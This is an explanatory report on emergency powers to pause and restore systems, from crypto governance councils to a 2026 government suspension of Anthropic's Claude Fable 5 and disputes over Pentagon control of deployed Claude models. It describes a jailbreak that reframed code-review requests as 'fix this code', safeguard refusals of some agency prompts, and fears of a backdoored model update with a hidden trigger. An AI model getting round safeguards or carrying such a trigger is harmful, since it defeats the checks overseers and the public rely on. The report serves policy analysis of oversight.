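Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said there were no controls for switching off the payments and that any change would take seven days. In The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded*, he estimated that at most 280,000 COMP, worth about $80 million, could be lost, which was the amount in the faulty contract. But a separate reserve contract could refill it, and somebody triggered a transfer during the wait. This raised the amount at risk to 490,000 COMP, or about $150 million,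 according to CoinMarketCap.

Within hours of the discovery, one member submitted Proposal 63 to stop the rewards temporarily. It passed by about 1.05 million votes to 162,000, but its author cancelled it on 6 October because it would have broken other companies' software. Proposal 64, which corrected the error without this side effect, took effect on 8 October, nine days after the fault appeared. Another proposal was meant to restore normal payments for everyone and record who had received too much.

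By mid-October, users had returned 163,000 COMP, and about 200,000 COMP, worth roughly $60 million at the price CoinMarketCap used, were still missing. People had therefore taken about 363,000. The Block's first report put the figure at 168,000, so more than half of the wrongful claims probably came later. A quick pause could have prevented most of those later claims, but it could not have recovered the first 168,000. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to make the point that a power to pause does not undo payments the program has already made.

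The other companies' objections to Proposal 63 were reasonable, but they would have mattered less if the proposal had been for a pause of a few hours. Members were voting on a stop that could not begin for a week and would need another vote to lift. People are reluctant to impose a restriction that is slow to reverse, even when they agree that something is wrong.

### Small councils with the power to pause

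Aave, another lending service, already had a small group of "guardians" who could pause it. When someone reported a weakness in November 2023, Aave paused the affected markets, then used its ordinary voting process to manage the repair and reopening. Madhwal and colleagues present this as the intended division of labour between a small group that acts quickly and a larger one that decides what happens next.

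*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) compares response times in 52 well-documented cases, grouped by who had the authority to act.

| Who could act | Cases | Median time to contain the problem | Average success in containing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of keyholders | 38 | about 30 minutes | 38% |
| A council with a defined mandate | 9 | 60–90 minutes | 54% |
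| A vote or similar community decision | 5 | days to weeks | 88% |

The last column doesn't show that votes are the best way to stop an attack. In some of the bottom row's cases, someone else had already frozen the stolen money, and the vote decided what to do with it. The difference between keyholders and councils is also weak evidence, because there are only nine council cases and the two groups may have faced different kinds of attack. The difference in speed is more convincing because it is large and has an obvious cause.

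The Sui blockchain is an example of a quick freeze followed by a vote. In May 2025, thieves took $220 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs on it. The validators, who process Sui's transactions, refused any from two of the thieves' addresses, which froze $162 million. Moving that money required a change to the system, so Cetus asked for a vote. Validators and other holders with 90.9% of the voting stake approved. The Sui Foundation abstained to stay neutral. The money then went into an account that requires four of six keyholders to approve any spending.

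Moving money needs a higher level of consent than freezing it, because a freeze is easy to reverse, while a mistaken transfer could permanently give someone's property to the wrong person. StakeWise, a service for earning interest on cryptocurrency, gave a seven-party emergency group both powers. After thieves attacked Balancer, a cryptocurrency exchange, in November 2025, the group destroyed the thieves' StakeWise tokens and issued replacements to an account its members controlled, recovering $20.7 million. The StakeWise team then began a vote to give up this power, presumably because it could be used to take anyone's tokens.

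Madhwal and colleagues list five things that determine how dangerous an emergency power is: what it can affect, what triggers it, who holds it, how long its effects last, and whether the members can review or reverse them. At Liqwid, a lending service on another blockchain, the number of signatures required depends on the power being used. One member of the core team can halt part of the system in 5 to 15 minutes if price data fails, while a general pause needs four signatures.

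Attackers also target the keys. In October 2024, attackers stole $50 million from Radiant Capital after breaking into the devices that developers used to sign transactions. The theft began at 15:46 UTC, and Radiant's council had paused the service on every affected blockchain by 17:40. Removing the compromised signers from the group that controlled the system took until 22:10. If the same keys had also controlled the emergency pause, the attackers might have been able to block it.

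A quick restriction can also fail. During the Balancer attack, Sonic Labs froze suspected thieves' addresses within two hours. The freeze stopped direct transfers, but the thieves could still sign permission for a different address to move the money, and 78.5% of it escaped.

### Whether a wide vote is a wide check

The argument for requiring a vote before loosening anything depends on many people examining the proposal. Madhwal and colleagues measured voting power in 52 blockchain organisations in October 2026. In the median organisation, the largest representative held about 42% of the delegated votes, and the ten largest held about 98%. The representatives could reach the required turnout in 38 of the organisations, and in 24 of those, one representative could reach it alone.

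A proposal still has to win the vote, so one person can't necessarily pass it alone. But a week-long process dominated by two or three people may delay a change by a week without adding much scrutiny. The number of independent people who examined the change would measure scrutiny better than the number of eligible voters.

### What a standing emergency power costs

Many blockchain users distrust emergency powers even when nobody uses them. Elem and Talmon include this in a formula for the expected cost of an arrangement *m*:

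cost(m) = C(m) + Σ Pr(h) × [T(m) × D(h) + B(m)]

C is the ongoing harm from having a small group with special power. For each type of incident *h*, Pr is its probability, D is the damage per hour, T is the time the arrangement takes to contain it, and B is the disruption the response causes. The earlier calculation of the best quorum left out C because it assumed the company already had the power to stop its model.

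Suppose, using invented numbers, that a service holds $50 million and has a 5% chance each year of an attack that drains $1 million an hour. A council that pauses the service after 90 minutes limits the loss to $1.5 million. If pausing requires a seven-day vote, the service loses all $50 million. Ignoring disruption from the pause, the council saves about $2.4 million a year on average, so it is worth having if users' distrust of it costs less than that.

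The formula works less well for very fast attacks. Some thefts happen in a single transaction, and a council that needs an hour to act can only prevent a repeat. Elem and Talmon also concede that nobody can measure the cost of distrust with much confidence. They try to estimate it from the tone of online posts, which is crude because people who post about a theft may not resemble the service's other users.

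Some developers try to reduce the distrust by making the power to pause expire. Balancer allowed emergency pauses in some of its trading pools only for a fixed period after launch. When thieves attacked in November 2025, that period had ended for an older type of pool, so nobody could pause it. A newer type was still within its period, and the team paused it and contained the loss.

Norway's ban expired after three months, but its authority kept the power to act in a future emergency. Balancer lost its power to pause on a date chosen before anyone knew about the weakness. Elem and Talmon recommend that a power to pause should end only after the code has passed specific security tests, and that councils should need regular reappointment. Reappointment is probably the better safeguard, because code can pass every test and still contain a fault that nobody thought to look for.

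## The government-ordered suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models in under nine hours. One department ordered the withdrawal, but the models could return only after officials agreed, and the heads of several agencies had a say in that decision. The public model came back 19 days after the order. US drug-label rules also make a protective step easier to take than to reverse, but drug makers know those rules in advance, whereas Anthropic had no such rules to consult.

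Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and repairing weaknesses in important software before attackers find them.

### The executive order and the release

On 2 June, a week before the release, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement with AI developers. The director of the NSA would decide which models were good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before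 releasing it to other trusted partners.

The order also states that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing a model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) pointed out that this clause does not address export controls, which the government used against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

Anthropic released both models on 9 June, before the voluntary arrangement existed. Officials complain in Axios' *They screwed us* that the company failed to "honor" the order. They may have meant the spirit of the order, because Anthropic had no procedure to follow yet.

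The government had nevertheless examined Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes thousands of hours of testing before the launch by the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's staff. The Commerce Department found no significant concerns in its tests, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article.

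Accounts differ on whether anyone approved the release. A source close to Anthropic said that the company had notified the government several times and that nobody objected, whereas Anthropic has also spoken of explicit approval. The law did not require approval, so Anthropic could release the model without it, but the lack of objection did not protect the company when the government ordered the suspension three days later.

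### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells access to its models. Its researchers found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past some of the safeguards, and they promptly told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with the White House about something else. Officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a source who says that Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials.

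| Date and time (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, about noon | Officials ask to speak to Anthropic's chief executive |
| 12 June, 1:00–1:15 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's order |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users have lost access |
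| 26 June | The department lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened in the hours before the order. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's side says the first call came without warning at about 1 p.m. According to a person close to the company, officials first asked for Dario Amodei, its chief executive, at around noon and had him on the phone within an hour and 15 minutes. Anthropic offered other senior leaders in the meantime. The wait for Amodei was almost as long as the deadline that officials then set.

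Accounts also differ on whether Anthropic refused to act. David Sacks, who had recently left his post as the administration's AI adviser, wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak and that "Dario refused". A person briefed on the calls disputed this and said Anthropic was happy to discuss the concerns. Amodei did argue that the bypass was narrow and much less dangerous than a general one. The deadline passed at about 2:45 p.m., and the order came more than two and a half hours later.

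Commerce could issue the order quickly because few people had to sign it. It used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, testified that other agencies did not review the letter and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). Ordinary export licence applications also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments. The decision still came from the top of the government. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Amodei that day at Trump's direction.

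### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it. The order therefore covered foreign users in the US, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans.

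Even with passport checks, the company would have had trouble applying the order. The New York Times article treats green-card holders as covered, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* interprets the regulation's definition of a foreign person as excluding lawful residents.

Anthropic had narrower ways to restrict Fable 5 than suspending it. Its safety classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless to reduce the chance that a harmful one gets through, and Anthropic can widen this "safety margin". But Amazon's researchers had mostly asked the model to fix faulty code, so a hurried change broad enough to block their requests might also have blocked much ordinary programming. Anthropic could also have sent all programming requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Either measure would have annoyed programmers but left the rest of the service running.

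Officials did not ask for a partial restriction. According to Herrera and Nolan, they gave Anthropic a choice between fixing the jailbreak and withdrawing the models, and 90 minutes was too short to train and test a new classifier. Export controls were a poor substitute for a partial restriction because they govern who may receive a technology, not which requests it may answer. Axios' sources called the order a "blunt instrument" used in haste.

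The lack of a narrower tool doesn't fully explain why the shutdown was so broad. When Amodei called Lutnick that night to point out that the letter would take the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios. Officials had asked for a complete withdrawal that afternoon. A nationality check would have let Anthropic lawfully keep serving Americans, but the government might then have looked for another way to take the models offline.

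The suspension was more clearly too broad in the case of Mythos 5. The jailbreak bypassed safeguards that Mythos users were never meant to have, so it was no reason to cut off organisations the government had already approved. Officials were separately worried about which organisations had access. The government had approved 111 for the earlier Mythos model, but Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One of these was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. The company named in press reports denies this. Anthropic says it cut off one global telecommunications company as soon as the government asked. Similar requests could have dealt with any others.

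Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick narrowed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 by exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Mayer Brown (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the exemption covered over 100 companies and federal agencies. If the government and Anthropic had agreed on such a list before the launch, these organisations might never have lost access. A list could not have helped most users of Fable 5, which Anthropic had offered to hundreds of millions of people.

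The order may also have exceeded the department's powers. *Harvard Law Review* explains that the export bureau has usually counted technology as released when someone hands over an object such as source code, while a Fable user only sends questions and gets answers. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, yet it restricted foreigners from all countries. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order, which the department withdrew a week later.

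### What each side knew on 12 June

The government's strongest argument was based on Anthropic's own statement that models as capable as Mythos were too dangerous to release to the public without safeguards. If a few prompts could defeat those safeguards, the public already had access to the dangerous version. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that, if so, the model could pose the kind of foreseeable risk that leads governments to intervene with other technologies.

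Officials asked the NSA about Amazon's findings and then felt they had "proof", according to Cai and Haslett. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could obtain the models, the Miami Herald reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos, according to one person cited in Albergotti's (2026) *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Nobody has published evidence for this, and Anthropic says the White House never raised it with the company.

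The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had described the evidence only by phone. But Anthropic had seen a demonstration of the jailbreak and a report that it believed to be the basis of the order. It objected that the technique had uncovered a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It also argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent legal process.

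Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and sits on one of the Commerce Department's technical advisory committees, read the report at Anthropic's request. She describes the experiment in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers asked three Claude models to review code for security problems, using open-source code with known weaknesses and new code with weaknesses they had planted. Fable 5 refused. When the researchers instead asked the models to "fix this code", they got repairs, which they turned into test scripts for those repairs in several manual steps. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and thinks blocking it would make the model worse at repairing software.

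By 15 June, 76 security experts and executives had signed an open letter against the order, according to Cybersecurity Dive. But Moussouris believed that she was the only outside expert who had read the report. The signatories argued that models of the Mythos class were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting weaknesses, while Anthropic says that Mythos 5 does this better than any other model. If the signatories are right, the government had less to fear and Anthropic had less reason to keep Mythos 5 from the public.

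Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published when the models returned, reports that several less capable models found the same weaknesses as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a weakness, and all eight other models Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but some officials had reached a similar view by 13 June. They told the New York Times that Amazon's document was misleading because GPT-5.5 had the same worrying abilities.

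The government has given much less detail. Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and referred to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. Outsiders can't easily check that evaluation, since officials had reportedly told CAISI shortly before the launch to stop publishing its results. Accounts of the NSA's role conflict. The New York Times reported that NSA officials took no part in the 12 June decision, while the Washington Post reported that the agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before the launch.

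On the public evidence, the jailbreak did not justify withdrawing both models worldwide, so the suspension was probably a false stop. Proof that a hostile group had used Mythos would change that conclusion, at least for Mythos 5.

### The conditions of return

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington for talks by Sunday 14 June, but the talks ended two days later without agreement. According to press reports, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. No developer knows how to build these, so keeping that condition would have amounted to a permanent ban.

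The eventual solution was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. An official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA found Anthropic's first changes inadequate and asked for more. The agency heads then gave their approval one after another.

Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. This figure doesn't measure how well Fable 5 resists new techniques. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says, however, that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

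CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. This seems to conflict with the official's account that CAISI had rejected the first fixes. Both accounts could be true if the safeguards were strong in general but weak against this technique.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming, though Anthropic has not said how many more. When it blocks a request, a weaker model answers instead. After Fable 5 returned, Moussouris criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" that get in defenders' way and waste computing power. If Anthropic's tests are right, the change took a useful function away from honest users while attackers could still get the same help from other models.

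*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) summarises a letter in which Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and later models. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

Anthropic's own list is more specific. It promised the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to warn officials about serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a common industry standard. Anthropic was already doing some of this and presents the rest as its own proposals, so it is impossible to tell how much the government extracted. But an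 authority that must approve a restoration has leverage to ask for things that have little to do with the original fault.

The models returned in stages. On 1 July, Fable 5 became available worldwide through Anthropic's own products, but customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services had to wait longer. Mythos 5 was still limited to a set of US organisations while Anthropic negotiated access for its other partners, including those abroad.

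### Nine hours to stop and 19 days to return

Just under nine hours passed between the first demand and the shutdown of Fable 5, and 19 days between the order and the model's return, about 50 times as long. Other counts range from 18 days, in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), to 20, in Axios. Anthropic hasn't said when the new classifier was ready, so the wait for approval can't be separated from the time spent on repairs. Once the return was approved, putting the decision into effect took only about a day.

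Restoring a suspended model slowly can be the right choice, as OpenAI's hasty restart in July 2026 showed. But if the suspension was a mistake, each extra day of delay adds to the harm.

Officials should also need stronger evidence to order a stop that they expect to last longer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that missing a real emergency would do 100 times as much harm as one day without the model. A one-day stop is then justified if the chance of a real emergency is above about 1%. If the model will stay off for 19 days whatever officials learn in the meantime, the chance has to be above about 16%. A government that promised to review its order within a day or two could therefore reasonably act on weaker evidence, but Lutnick's order applied "until further notice".

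Nobody has calculated how much damage the suspension did. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that a British member of parliament said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. But the model had been public for only three days, and Anthropic's other models stayed available, so few customers can have come to depend on it. Withdrawing a model that had been in use for a year would probably do much more damage.

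This was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model in wide public use, and the company was already suing over a separate dispute with the Pentagon. The times may therefore be a poor guide to how long the next stop or return would take. The case showed that a government can have a model withdrawn worldwide within hours, without published criteria. It is unclear whether the suspension prevented an attack, because nobody knows what attackers would have done with Fable 5 during those 19 days.

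Other developers have had to consider this power. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the route in the June order. Officials finished the order's voluntary framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. A developer outside the discussions would struggle to know what might lead to the next suspension or how to end it.

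### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic therefore began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have;
- breadth, or how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
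- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

Anthropic published a fuller draft after Fable 5 returned. The four scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the final level if the scores seem to understate the danger, for example when no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

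The jailbreak in Amazon's report would probably be rated CJS-0, because in Anthropic's own tests every model could produce the same exploit. If there had been an agreed scale, the argument on 12 June could have been about whether other models matched Fable 5, which engineers can test in hours. Someone other than the developer should run that test, but the draft doesn't specify who.

Measuring the gain against other available tools means that a jailbreak's score can fall over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious weakness in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed it before then would have scored high, but one that reveals it today scores zero because every scanner can find it. That makes sense for an old weakness that most organisations have repaired. But if several companies released equally dangerous models at about the same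 time, a jailbreak of any one of them could score low because attackers could use another. Anthropic's scaling policy requires extra approval when the company relies heavily on a similar argument to go ahead with a model.

The scale is also meant to determine how fast Anthropic responds. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as those attackers are using to cripple banks or power grids, the company promises to begin temporary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock. But it has set no time limit for confirming the severity, so the model could keep running while people debate the score. OpenAI's half-hour pause rule for its research systems avoids this problem.

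## Customers, cloud providers and regulators with a say over changes

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because it controlled access to the model. Developers do not always have that control, because some customers choose which version of a model they use and others run copies that the developer cannot reach. Governments can be customers, and they can also order a developer to restrict a model or report what went wrong with it.

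### Customers who stay on an old version

A business that builds software on a model often "pins" it, meaning that the software keeps using one particular version until the developer retires it. A bank that has spent three months testing a model on loan letters, for example, doesn't want a different model to suddenly start writing them. Pinning lets each customer veto updates to its own service.

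The veto also applies to safety corrections. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer releases a corrected version and half of the remaining users of the old version switch each month. After three months, an eighth of customers are still using the faulty version. Over the whole switch, total exposure to the fault is the same as if every customer had used the faulty version for about six weeks.

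The developer can force the switch by retiring the old version early, but customers then have little time to test the new one. If requests still pass through the developer's servers, it may be better to keep the old weights and tighten the filters around them. This can surprise customers, because a pinned model may start refusing requests overnight. A contract could avoid disputes by listing which parts of the service are fixed and allowing emergency restrictions on the rest.

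Customers also ask for changes. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. The agency needed the model's restrictions loosened, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to loosen them. The episode appears in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which is also the best public account of who can change a model once it is inside a government system.

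### Claude in military systems

Many customers reach a model through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. If the provider runs its own copy, the developer needs the provider's cooperation to update or withdraw the model. For military systems, another party must also approve changes. Since March 2025, the Pentagon has used versions of Claude made for national security work and supplied through Anthropic's partners.

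No one rebutted Anthropic's evidence about this arrangement. After Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or read the prompts. The military version has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. In April, Anthropic told an appeals court that it had no "kill switch" for these copies, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

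Updates also need other people's approval. Anthropic can't patch a model the way engineers patch ordinary software, so it has to train a replacement. The cloud providers and the Pentagon test the replacement before anyone may use it in operations. They give it realistic prompts and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests.

This protects the Pentagon from a bad update but slows an urgent repair. If the cloud provider's tests took two days and the Pentagon's took five, running them at the same time would delay a repair by five days and running them in sequence would delay it by seven, in addition to the time for training. The Pentagon would have to stop using the faulty model in the meantime. It might not know to do so, since Anthropic is more likely to hear about a fault from its other customers. Anthropic could warn the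 Pentagon, but the Pentagon would decide whether to stop using the model.

### The dispute over permitted uses

Anthropic's contracts barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked for a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

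On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he would declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company.

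Emil Michael, an under secretary, gave the official reasons in a four-page memo the next business day. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and wrote that the company wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the limits themselves. Still, the complaint had some substance, because an operation may not be able to wait for a company's executives to take a call.

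The Pentagon did not treat the danger as an emergency in its own systems. It gave its staff up to 180 days to remove Claude, and Anthropic was to keep supplying the model during that time. If the Pentagon had really expected sabotage during a battle, it would probably have moved faster, though it may have depended on Claude too much to do so.

### The rulings in California and Washington

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. The law in that case, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin held that the law was aimed at covert acts, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms.

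The government's account of the danger changed during the case. On 17 March, Michael declared that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. A week later, he wrote only about the danger in updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers said that access to a model already in use was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They worried instead that Anthropic might deliver a new version it had secretly "poisoned".

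Judge Lin replied that many software suppliers could try that. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case rested on distrust of Anthropic, based mainly on the company's public criticism. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. She also found that Hegseth had not considered less intrusive measures, though the law required him to. On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which counted against the government. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

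The second case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the Pentagon's lack of trust in Anthropic could be reason enough for the label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September those two judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, formed the majority that rejected Anthropic's challenge by two votes to one. They found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a risk covered by the law, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from doing authorised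 work, according to Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk. According to the summary in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, she argued that it did, but this must be a mistake, because that was the majority's position. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words supported the opposite reading.

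On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the court will agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. While the request is pending, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, even though a court has found the parallel designation unlawful.

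### Why the maker and the user see the same power differently

A developer that can change a model after delivery can repair a fault, block a new kind of attack or withdraw the model. It could also alter or remove the model while a customer is in the middle of a job. An army using a model in combat might lose lives if someone stopped the model by mistake, which would justify requiring more agreement before anyone switches it off. But if the model wrongly identifies targets and no one stops it, civilians, who have no vote on the shutdown, bear much of the harm.

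The evidence before Judge Lin showed no technical basis for the fear of a remote shutdown. The fear of a doctored update is harder to dismiss, because testing can't rule one out. If a hidden fault appeared in one prompt in a million, 10,000 test prompts would have about a 1% chance of revealing it. A saboteur could also choose a trigger that no tester would think of. The Pentagon's tests are therefore good protection against accidental faults in an update, but weaker protection against deliberate sabotage.

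That argument applies to every company that sells the Pentagon a model. Unlike some of the others, Anthropic says openly which uses it objects to. It also trains its models to follow human values as it understands them, and a military user could reasonably worry that this training will one day make a model refuse a lawful order. But a supplier that states its limits in a contract gives the customer a chance to choose another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. Punishing that openness would encourage suppliers to keep their objections private, so the Pentagon would know less about what it was buying.

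### Duties to report and duties to stop

Regulators can require a developer to report an incident to them, stop the model, or both. Current laws cover reporting much more than stopping a model.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) points out that the New York law also covers incidents a company reasonably believes have happened, while California's requires a report only once an incident has definitely happened. This difference may matter more than the length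 of the deadline, since a company can spend weeks establishing what happened.

Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 and that it will take effect on 1 January 2027. The act's main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same threshold as in California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that lawmakers cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden companies to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped this ban, which was the closest the bill came to a duty to stop.

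Neither state can order a company to switch off a model under these laws. But both states require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a company promises in its framework to withdraw a model under certain conditions and then doesn't, the state can seek a penalty. The laws therefore require a company to withdraw a model only when its framework says it will, and the largest developers have promised little about withdrawing models already in use.

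| Rule | Deadline for reporting | Duty or power to stop |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Only what the company's own framework promises |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Only what the company's own framework promises |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the gravest disruption | Provider must correct or withdraw; customer must suspend use; authorities can order withdrawal |
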